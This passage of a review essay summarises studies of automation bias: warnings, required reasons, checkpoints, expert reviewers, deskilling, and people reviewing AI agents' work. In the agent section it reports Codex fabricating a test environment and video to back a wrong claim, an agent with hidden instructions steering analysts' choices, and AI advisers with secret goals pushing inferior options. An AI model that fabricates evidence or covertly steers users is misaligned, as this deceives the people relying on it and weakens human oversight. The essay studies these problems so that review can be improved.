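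In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested the effect of making students in a university data science course explain why they accepted or rejected AI suggestions. Students wrote a short proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were deliberately flawed, for example because they cited invented research or recommended irrelevant data. The main comparison was between 65 students who only accepted or rejected each suggestion and 64 who also had to write a reason each time.

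Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81%, but this difference was not significant. Their d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, was about 1.3, compared with about 0.5 for the others. This is some of the clearest evidence that an interface can make people better at telling good output from bad, not just more wary.

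The improvement took time. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was almost five minutes with reasons and two minutes without. Many reasons were also shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with "Not really necessary", which did not show that they had found the fault.

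Making people decide on each suggestion separately may achieve little unless they must also give reasons. In the group of students who could accept all eight suggestions at once, 32% did so. In the group that had to decide on each one separately, 31% still accepted all eight. This fell to 16% in the group that also had to give reasons, although the difference from separate decisions alone was not quite statistically significant.

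### Warnings about AI error

A warning takes much less effort than a required reason. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with an imaginary disease. People classified pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI gave the right recommendation for 50 of 60 samples and the wrong one for the other ten, which all had the same mix of colours. In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong. In the other two experiments, the warned group read only that AI can be biased and make mistakes.

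| Errors on samples where the AI was wrong | No warning | Warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (175 students) | 29% | 13% | not tested |
| Experiment 2 (198 people) | about 30% | 17% | not tested |
| Experiment 3 (243 people) | 35% | 32% | 4% |

The warning helped in the first two experiments but had no significant effect in the third while people were using the AI. When the AI was right, warned and unwarned people made similarly few errors, so the warning did not make people more cautious in general. But the colours were easy to judge, so people were unlikely to reject a correct recommendation anyway.

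Vicente and Matute also conclude that emphasising the AI's error rate is better than emphasising its accuracy. In the first experiment, another group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct. This group made errors on 20% of the samples where the AI was wrong. The difference between 20% and 13% was not significant, so the experiment provides little support for choosing one wording over the other.

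The third experiment also suggests why warnings may fail. Of the people who received no warning, 81% said they had noticed errors. On average, those people estimated the AI's error rate at 19%, close to the true 17%. They already knew that the AI made mistakes, and the group without AI showed that the task was easy, but they didn't look carefully enough at the particular samples that the AI got wrong.

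After the AI was switched off, people who had used it without a warning still made errors on 24% of these samples, compared with 15% for people who had received a warning and 6% for people who had never used the AI. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that never used the AI. This is weak evidence that the warning helped people unlearn the AI's mistakes, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly.

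Results in other studies are similarly mixed. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, the reminder to verify was the only design that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice on the logic questions, but it made no significant difference to that balance on the estimates. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, every student saw a note that AI can make mistakes, but those who did not have to write reasons still accepted most of the flawed suggestions.

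### Mandatory checkpoints

A checkpoint stops the process until a person approves the next step. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built checkpoints into CoSLR, an AI system that helps researchers find studies on a topic and write a review of them. The researcher has to approve the search, choose the papers and approve the final report. A single confirmation is enough to pass each checkpoint.

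Sixty-three people, mostly researchers and students, used CoSLR for about 15 minutes and then filled in a questionnaire. They gave it good ratings for usability, and 22 of them (35%) reported high trust in its summaries and reports without additional human checking. People who expected to save more time tended to report more trust. Islam and colleagues conclude that mandatory checkpoints alone do not ensure that anyone verifies the output.

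The conclusion is reasonable, but the study relied on what people reported, so it cannot show how often they skipped the check. Some may have thought that "additional" meant checking beyond the checkpoints. The researchers did not assess whether the summaries were accurate, so it is unclear how much trust the summaries deserved. They also did not test a version of CoSLR without checkpoints for comparison.

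The participants' requests are perhaps more useful. They asked for clearer links to the source papers and stronger manual checkpoints, and 70% wanted more opportunities to intervene. Islam and colleagues suggest that a checkpoint could require the researcher to open a cited source or confirm particular claims. They would require this only at the stages where a mistake does the most damage, because doing it everywhere would use up the time the AI saves.

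### Whether the effects last

People get used to prompts. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* warns of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded, and suggests that a fixed reminder may work best for new or occasional users. Requiring people to give reasons could also become less effective over time. Some students repeated the same phrase within one class, and a reviewer who handles fifty cases a day has a much stronger incentive to do so.

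None of these experiments tested whether the benefit lasted for weeks. Buçinca and colleagues' study took about 15 minutes, Vicente and Matute's later experiments about 13 or 14, and Ghosh and colleagues' about an hour. In Beck and colleagues' study, people averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. They may have become faster through practice, become less careful, or found the later tables easier.

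An organisation could limit habituation by interrupting reviewers only where the stakes are high. A question about a specific conflict in the record should also be harder to ignore than a banner that never changes. Both ideas are plausible, but these experiments did not test either over time.

### Redesigning a screen for clinical summaries

Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft a summary of each patient's stay. The doctor sees the finished draft under a warning that AI can make mistakes, and can sign it with one click. To change anything, the doctor has to open an editor, retype the sentence and explain the change. The hospital could redesign the screen as follows.

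| Change | Supporting finding | What nobody tested directly in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draft appears, the doctor notes the main diagnosis, current medicines and allergies from the record. The AI does not see the notes. | Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing people to think first reduced acceptance of wrong advice. | Whether the notes help doctors notice omissions in a long text |
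| The passage behind each sentence appears beside it. | Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources. | Passages that appear automatically, and doctors working with real patient records |
| Where the record gives two doses, the screen asks which is current. | *AI Watchdog* reports that assessments phrased as questions improved people's discernment. | Questions about conflicts in a medical record |
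| Correcting a medicine takes no more effort than accepting it, because the doctor can choose from the values in the record. | Beck and colleagues found that extra work for rejections led people to miss more errors. | Whether a list of values helps, which rests on design advice |
| The doctor gives a short reason for accepting or changing each high-risk item. | Tao and colleagues found that reasons for both decisions improved discrimination. | Reasons for only some items, and use by doctors |

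The first change is mainly meant to catch omissions, such as a missing allergy, which the doctor's own notes would reveal. The redesign leaves out coloured highlights based on word probabilities because they made people wary of good advice too. The general warning can stay because it takes almost no effort to keep, but the hospital shouldn't count on it.

The time needed to give reasons is the easiest to predict. In the student experiment, giving a reason added about 22 seconds per decision. With three high-risk items in each summary and 20 summaries a day, each doctor would spend about 22 extra minutes a day, not counting the notes or the extra reading. Requiring a reason for every sentence in a 30-sentence summary would add about 11 minutes per summary, or more than three and a half hours a day.

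The hospital would have to test the complete screen, because features that help separately may not help when combined. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people who answered both sets of questions did not do significantly better than people who answered none, although they rated the combination as the most helpful. In a fair test, doctors would check summaries with known errors on the old and new screens, and the hospital would count both the errors they missed and the correct statements they changed. The hospital should repeat the test after a few months, once the new screen has become routine.

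## Does expert knowledge protect a reviewer from AI errors?

Most of the interface experiments tested students or online workers, but organisations usually assign review to someone trained in the field. In most studies that compare levels of experience, experts follow wrong advice less often than beginners do, though the size of the difference varies widely. In one experiment, very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases where the advice was wrong, while in another, radiologists still in training lost almost no accuracy.

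### Wrong advice at different levels of experience

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists score mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested score, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis.

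Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right. The least experienced radiologists scored 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced scored 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. Testing these radiologists only on cases that the AI got right would have hidden nearly all the benefit of experience.

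These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so some of the fall comes from losing good advice. The study can't show how much comes from following bad advice. Sánchez adds that the simulated AI made far more errors than systems in clinical use do, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

Two smaller studies found stronger protection. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents, half of whom were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The residents read 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. In *Automation bias in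 AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, with and without AI.

| Study | What the figures compare | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct BI-RADS scores with right advice, then with wrong advice | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct plans for the patient with right advice, then with wrong advice | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |
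| Aneurysm study | Scans rated unremarkable without AI, then with a false AI finding | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

The senior residents coped with wrong advice much better than Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced radiologists despite having less training, probably because the tasks differed. The residents read written reports that already described what the scan showed, so a low risk estimate obviously contradicted a description of a suspicious lump. The radiologists had to interpret the mammogram themselves. Years of experience are therefore a poor guide to how well someone will resist wrong advice on a different task.

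In the aneurysm study, the least and most experienced readers did equally well without AI on the scans where it raised false alarms, with each group rating 19 of 30 as unremarkable. Once the AI had marked something, the most experienced group still rated 19 that way, but the least experienced group rated only seven that way. The beginners evidently abandoned right answers that they could find alone. With so few readers, though, one or two unusual people could have produced much of the difference.

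### Physicians trained to use AI

Training in how AI fails might help experts resist its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

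Physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians lost about 28 points on those cases. About 70% of the participants in both groups chose to look at the AI's advice, which was optional, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

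The trial shows that the course did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. As Sánchez points out, it can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so some physicians might have missed the same diagnoses on their own.

### Experts who gave up a right answer

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. More than half of the experts had over 15 years of experience. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI whose estimates were very accurate for about half of the images.

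The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), the expert had been right without AI but gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, a correct AI estimate led the expert to correct a mistake.

The 7% understates how susceptible the experts were, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, where this kind of error could not occur. But people's estimates vary from one occasion to the next, so some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI.

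By this count, the AI made slightly more answers wrong than it corrected. But the experts' average error in estimating the true percentages was smaller with the AI, at about 12 points compared with 14 without it. Whether the AI helped therefore depends on whether the hospital needs to know the percentage itself or only which side of 25% it falls on.

The AI's answer could usually mislead the experts even if they didn't accept it outright. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's estimate had almost as much weight as their own. An expert who would have said 20% but saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically end up near 30%, on the other side of the threshold. When the experts had only ten seconds per image, they gave the AI's estimate more weight. They gave up right answers no more often, but their average error when they gave one up was 28 points instead of 19.

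Experts can also overlook what the AI fails to mark. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors. But the same people read the cases with and without AI, so it is better evidence than Dratsch and colleagues' experiment that AI can make experts perform worse than they would alone.

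### Family doctors and a skin-disease AI

The most optimistic claim for expertise comes from a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared 623 members of the public with 153 primary care physicians. The public decided whether photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph without a list to choose from. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation by a language model.

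When the AI was right, the public's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with the written explanation and 8.6 with the answer alone. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and 14.6 without one. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whatever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise acts as a "cognitive firewall".

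But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would have shown no loss of accuracy. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, but in this task that diagnosis was usually wrong. The physicians also left much of the AI's good advice unused. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, while the AI was right in about 79% of cases.

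Xu and colleagues also gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. They called participants "deferential" if they got cases right only when the AI was right, and this pattern was about 7 percentage points more common among students than physicians. This is some evidence that training helps, but the label also fits someone who ignores the AI and cannot diagnose the few cases it gets wrong. The difference could therefore come partly from the physicians' greater skill at diagnosis rather than a greater willingness to disagree with the AI.

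Physicians also seemed less protected when they saw the AI's answer first. A larger share of them deferred to the AI, and the increase was greatest, at 19 percentage points, among those who got written explanations. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu describes this as a form of automation bias that affects even physicians. However, seeing the answer first made no significant difference to their overall accuracy by the end of the task.

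### The same wrong grade from a colleague and from an AI

Experts may treat a machine's mistake differently from a person's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list that marked each answer right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was too harsh for some exercises, which had four right answers and a fair grade of 8, and too lenient for the rest, which had one right answer and a fair grade of 2. The researchers randomly told each teacher that either a colleague or an AI had proposed the grade.

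| Average distance from the fair grade | Colleague's proposal | AI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Proposal too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

For harsh proposals, the AI label increased the distance by 0.3 points after adjustment for differences between the teachers, which is 22% more than under a colleague's label. For lenient proposals, the label made no significant difference. Teachers were less willing to raise an unfairly low grade if they believed it came from an AI, but they corrected unfairly high grades about equally well under either label.

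Megalokonomou offers an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this is weak. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague for both harsh and lenient proposals, although the gap was smaller for harsh ones. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so the grading may have influenced the ratings.

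The effect of the AI label was clear among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but not among teachers without these traits. Goulas and colleagues warn against reading much into these comparisons because some of the confidence intervals overlap. Years of teaching made no significant difference.

The teachers barely needed their expertise, because the list showed which answers were right and they only had to add up the points. Yet on average they stayed well short of the fair grade, even when the proposal came from a colleague. Some may have wanted to give credit for effort, but the result also suggests that a proposed answer can influence experts no matter who supplies it. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

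### Skill, confidence and difficult cases

An expert who has reached an answer independently can notice when the AI's answer differs. In Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study, residents rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Senior residents gave right estimates a median rating of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, while junior residents' medians were 4 and 3. Experts also know where errors tend to go unnoticed, such as in figures that break a field's reporting rules. Most people missed these in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

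Expert knowledge doesn't enable reviewers to notice when the AI has influenced them. The pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues felt more confident with the AI than without it, and the more confident they felt while using it, the more they relied on it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that when radiology residents kept their score for a mammogram but became more or less confident in it, their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. A reviewer's confidence when approving an output may therefore come from the AI, so it is not independent evidence that the output is correct.

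A reviewer's confidence before seeing the AI's answer might be more useful. Pathologists who had been more confident on their own relied on the AI slightly less, though the result was only borderline significant. More experienced pathologists also relied on it less. But Rosbach and colleagues' measure counts any movement towards the AI's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

Some experts resist good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and, on average, performed no better with them. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. If both come from the same scan, an unclear image could mislead the radiologist and the AI in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

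An expert's knowledge may not cover the kind of mistake the AI makes, and, as in the maze experiments, it also matters how hard the output is to check. DHInsights describes experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In one experiment, doctors did not notice that patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment. They seemed no better at spotting the AI's classification errors than lay people in an earlier study. To find such errors, a doctor has to compare results across many patients, which is a different skill from diagnosing one.

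Overall, the evidence suggests that skill at the particular task protects reviewers from AI errors more than confidence or seniority does. Researchers can't fully separate these factors, because they can't randomly assign people 15 years of experience, and experienced people differ from beginners in other ways too. An organisation choosing reviewers would learn more from how well they handle similar cases without AI than from their job titles.

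### Losing skill through reliance on AI

People's unassisted skill may decline once AI does part of their work, as Bainbridge's point about lost practice suggests. The main evidence that this happens with medical AI is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which is the only direct evidence Sánchez found.

Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI routinely. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

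Sánchez treats the result as an early warning rather than proof. Nobody assigned the doctors to AI at random, so changes in the patients, the season or general trends could have caused some or all of the drop. The study also can't show whether the effect lasts or occurs in other specialties. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They might have searched less carefully without AI because they had become used to its alerts.

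A hospital has to weigh this possible loss against the benefit of using AI. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also describes, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Patients may be better off if the AI is always available, even if their doctors become worse without it. But doctors still need to find the growths that the AI misses, and the Polish study did not measure whether they became worse at that.

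Some of Vicente and Matute's participants repeated the AI's mistakes after it was switched off, but they were lay people who had used it for only minutes, so this may be weak evidence about doctors with years of practice.

Sánchez proposes that health services evaluate regular tests of doctors' unassisted skill as a safety measure. A hospital could have its doctors handle some cases without AI, which would give them practice and show whether their performance was falling. In colonoscopy, though, those patients would lose the benefit of the AI, so the hospital might do better to test its doctors on recorded examinations.

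## What happens to review when an AI agent does the whole task?

Most of the experiments so far gave reviewers one answer at a time, such as a diagnosis or a grade, and the researchers usually knew whether it was right. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and work through many steps with little supervision. An analyst can give it a folder of data and a question and get back code, charts and a written conclusion, which is much more to review than a single answer.

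When an AI agent does the whole task, its decisions about how to do the work can determine the result, and the person may never notice them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the expert still makes the decisions that matter. In a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

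### More to check, and an agent that picks what the reviewer sees

Agents can produce more work than a person has time to read. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents each analysed the same survey data 20 times. Claude Code ran an average of 53 statistical models per analysis, compared with 16 for a sample of human research teams. At five minutes per model, a reviewer would need more than four hours to check an average Claude Code analysis.

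Agents also do more between human messages. Among Anthropic's staff, the longest uninterrupted run of Claude Code actions in a session rose from an average of 9.8 in February 2025 to 21.2 that August, according to OwnYourAI, a vendor that republished figures from a study by Anthropic (2025).

The reviewer then sees only part of this work, often a part the agent selected. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer looking at a short list of code changes after all the tests have passed. The reviewer may still not have seen the riskiest decisions.

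In data analysis, the selection can make the result misleading. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that an agent generally looks at the data before deciding which analysis to report, whereas standard statistical tests assume that someone chose the analysis in advance. Suppose a treatment has no effect and an agent tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks significant is 64%. If the agent reports only a significant one, a reviewer can check every line of that analysis and find nothing wrong. Unlike a human researcher's search, an agent's search can be replayed from the same prompt, so statisticians can study how it selects results. But a replay doesn't capture the choices of a researcher who sees the first result and rewrites the prompt.

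An agent can also produce the evidence for its own claims. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's agent Codex in mid-2025 which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and said that a test confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial environment to imitate it. Codex's next answer was right, and Luu thinks the agent saved time overall, but a reviewer who had accepted the video would have approved a wrong answer.

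People who delegate more of a task to an agent may understand less of it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted finishing less and spent the time breaking the task down and examining the agent's output. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the study can't show that delegating caused the invalid solutions.

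### A trial in which a coin chose the agent's opinion

Many decisions in an analysis have two or more defensible answers. A reviewer who looks only for errors could catch an invalid solution, but will find nothing wrong with any of these answers. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, Anthropic, October 2026) tested who makes such decisions when an expert works with an agent.

Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what, each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. Their task was to advise the board of a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end an advisory programme that about 40% of its members had joined. The board would expand the programme if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity.

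Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, a data scientist's commentary, sets out the choices the analysts faced on the way to a recommendation:

| Decision | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms directly, adjusting for their differences | Compare how farms changed over time |
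| Farms covered | All members | Only farms that had joined |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the programme | Expand it |

Each of the first four decisions could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. The threshold was 3% to 4%, so these decisions could determine whether the programme appeared worth expanding.

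Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. According to Cornelißen's German report on the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Herdağdelen and colleagues also measured three other effects:

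| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Switching after already taking a side | +53 | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicted with the analyst's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |

When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. The 53-point effect implies that analysts switched about 7% of the time when the agent agreed with them. On 77% of the decisions, though, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a side. On 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

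The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant, so the trial does not show whether arguing directly for a recommendation makes a difference. By that stage the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which may have made them harder to persuade. But the agent had already influenced how they produced that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

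Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An organisation therefore can't tell from such explanations how much of the judgment was the analyst's own. The other 85% may still have known that the agent influenced them, because people asked to justify a statistical method normally give reasons for the method, not the name of whoever suggested it.

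### What a random preference measures

Schemmer and colleagues' ratios for measuring reliance require a known correct answer, which questions about cause and effect usually lack. Netflix, for example, wants to know whether playing one of its games makes members less likely to cancel, but nobody can observe the same member both playing and not playing. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026), which describes Netflix's agent for such questions, notes that a correct answer is available only in simulations and a few special cases.

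Simply counting how often people agree with an agent does not solve the problem, because both may have good reasons to prefer the same option. Randomising the agent's preference does. The calculation is

effect = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

In the trial, the average effect was 72 points, equivalent to 86% of analysts choosing option A when the agent favoured A and 14% choosing it when the agent favoured B. If every analyst chose A whatever the agent argued, both shares would be 100% and the effect would be zero, even though the analysts would agree with the agent half of the time.

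This comes close to directly measuring the counterfactual that defines rubber-stamping. If nobody picks an option just because the agent opposes it, about 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently. The other 28% would have stayed the same, and half of those matched the agent by chance, so 86% of all decisions matched it.

An organisation could measure its own staff in the same way if it can find decisions where both options are acceptable. It would need many, because even with 100 independent decisions, split evenly between the two preferences, the margin of error on the effect is up to about 20 percentage points. It would also have to be sure that the options are equally good, or it would be giving people bad advice in half of its tests.

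The researchers acknowledge that the trial has limits. They told the agent to favour one side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. An agent without such instructions might be less persuasive. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Almost a third had at most two years of experience in data analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. None of these limits makes a 72-point effect likely to be due to chance, but the effect could be much smaller for people working on a subject they know well. Neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced it, though 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

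### When following the agent is reasonable

Deferring to the agent in this trial was not necessarily a mistake. Both options were defensible, so an analyst with no strong view lost little by accepting a well-argued suggestion, as they might from a colleague. Deliberating over how to weight the farms also leaves less time to look for real errors in the code.

The analysts who used the agent also seem to have done better work, though the agent may not be the reason. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that 6% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of analyses done without the agent (about three out of 50 and six out of 11). The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But the comparison group was only 11 people who had chosen not to use AI, and they may have been less skilled, less familiar with the tools or different in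 some other way. The coin flips support a conclusion about the agent's influence on choices, but not about its effect on quality, because nobody was assigned at random to work with or without it.

Deference does more harm when the agent's preference is bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a trial by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI about everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each decision had one best option and three inferior ones, so the trial measured mistakes as well as deference. AI advisers with a secret goal of promoting an inferior option raised the odds that people preferred it about fivefold to eightfold. More than three-quarters of the people who used them still called them helpful.

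Even where no option is better, a signature can mislead the people who rely on it. The cooperative's board would probably take an expert's report as evidence that an expert had weighed the choices. If the agent made most of them, the board has the agent's opinion and very little of the analyst's. According to Cornelißen, the researchers suggest that organisations decide which judgments a person needs to make and set aside time for them. They also suggest that agents present the best case for each option or ask for the person's view first. Turner advises analysts to be able to explain, before signing, how the conclusion might change under the alternatives.

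### Do agents make everyone's analysis alike?

One analyst's deference matters less if other analysts, using different advisers, reach their own conclusions. If they all use the same agent, its tendencies could end up in every report. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten analysts who followed it would produce mostly matching reports, which a reader could easily mistake for independent confirmations.

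Alizadeh and colleagues found more variety. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with identical data. The human teams' answers had ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. No agent's model exactly matched any human team's, but the agents' estimates were broadly similar to the human ones.

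These findings conflict less than they seem to. Alizadeh and colleagues counted every model an agent ran, whereas the 91% figure describes the options it settled on. An agent can try dozens of methods and still favour the same one each time. The tasks and model versions also differed, and the farming trial had too few people working without AI to show how much unaided analysts would have varied.

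The larger danger in the immigration study was in how the agent drew conclusions from its estimates. Asking Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis raised the share of runs concluding that the data supported it from 10% to 90%, but hardly changed the estimates. The agent mostly left out the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion, such as requiring four out of six results to be negative and statistically significant. By contrast, telling the agent that the researcher held anti-immigration views changed its methods but not its average estimates or conclusions.

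A reviewer who reran all the code would have reproduced the numbers and might have missed the problem. The safeguard is to set the rule before the agent sees the results, then check whether the conclusion follows from it. That takes minutes and does not require reading every model.

### Approval requests

While an agent works, a person can still supervise it by approving its actions. Many coding agents ask before they run a command or change a file. Cosmic, a software vendor summarising research by Anthropic, reports that 80% of actions came from agents with at least one safeguard and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

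Those figures measure how often people could intervene, not how often they examined anything. If an agent asked permission for each of 1,000 actions, about eight requests would be for irreversible actions, and the person would have to notice them among the other 992. A developer interviewed for *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" instead of discussing the agent's plan.

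Broader data are consistent with that one person's account. Felder and colleagues cite research in which developers who had seen more agent-written code changes approved more of them and wrote fewer comments on individual lines. They also cite HULA, a system in which engineers approved 82% of the plans that an agent successfully generated. Neither finding proves that the reviews were poor, since the agents may have improved or the developers may have learned which changes were safe.

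An organisation could interrupt people only when the stakes are high by letting an agent read files and run tests freely, and requiring approval only for actions such as deleting data, sending messages or spending money. This depends on software classifying the actions correctly, and an edit that looks harmless can cause serious damage later. Lumbroso notes that a second AI model increasingly checks such requests before, or instead of, a person. That reduces interruptions but leaves open what evidence the second model has.

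### Reviewing the plan before the code

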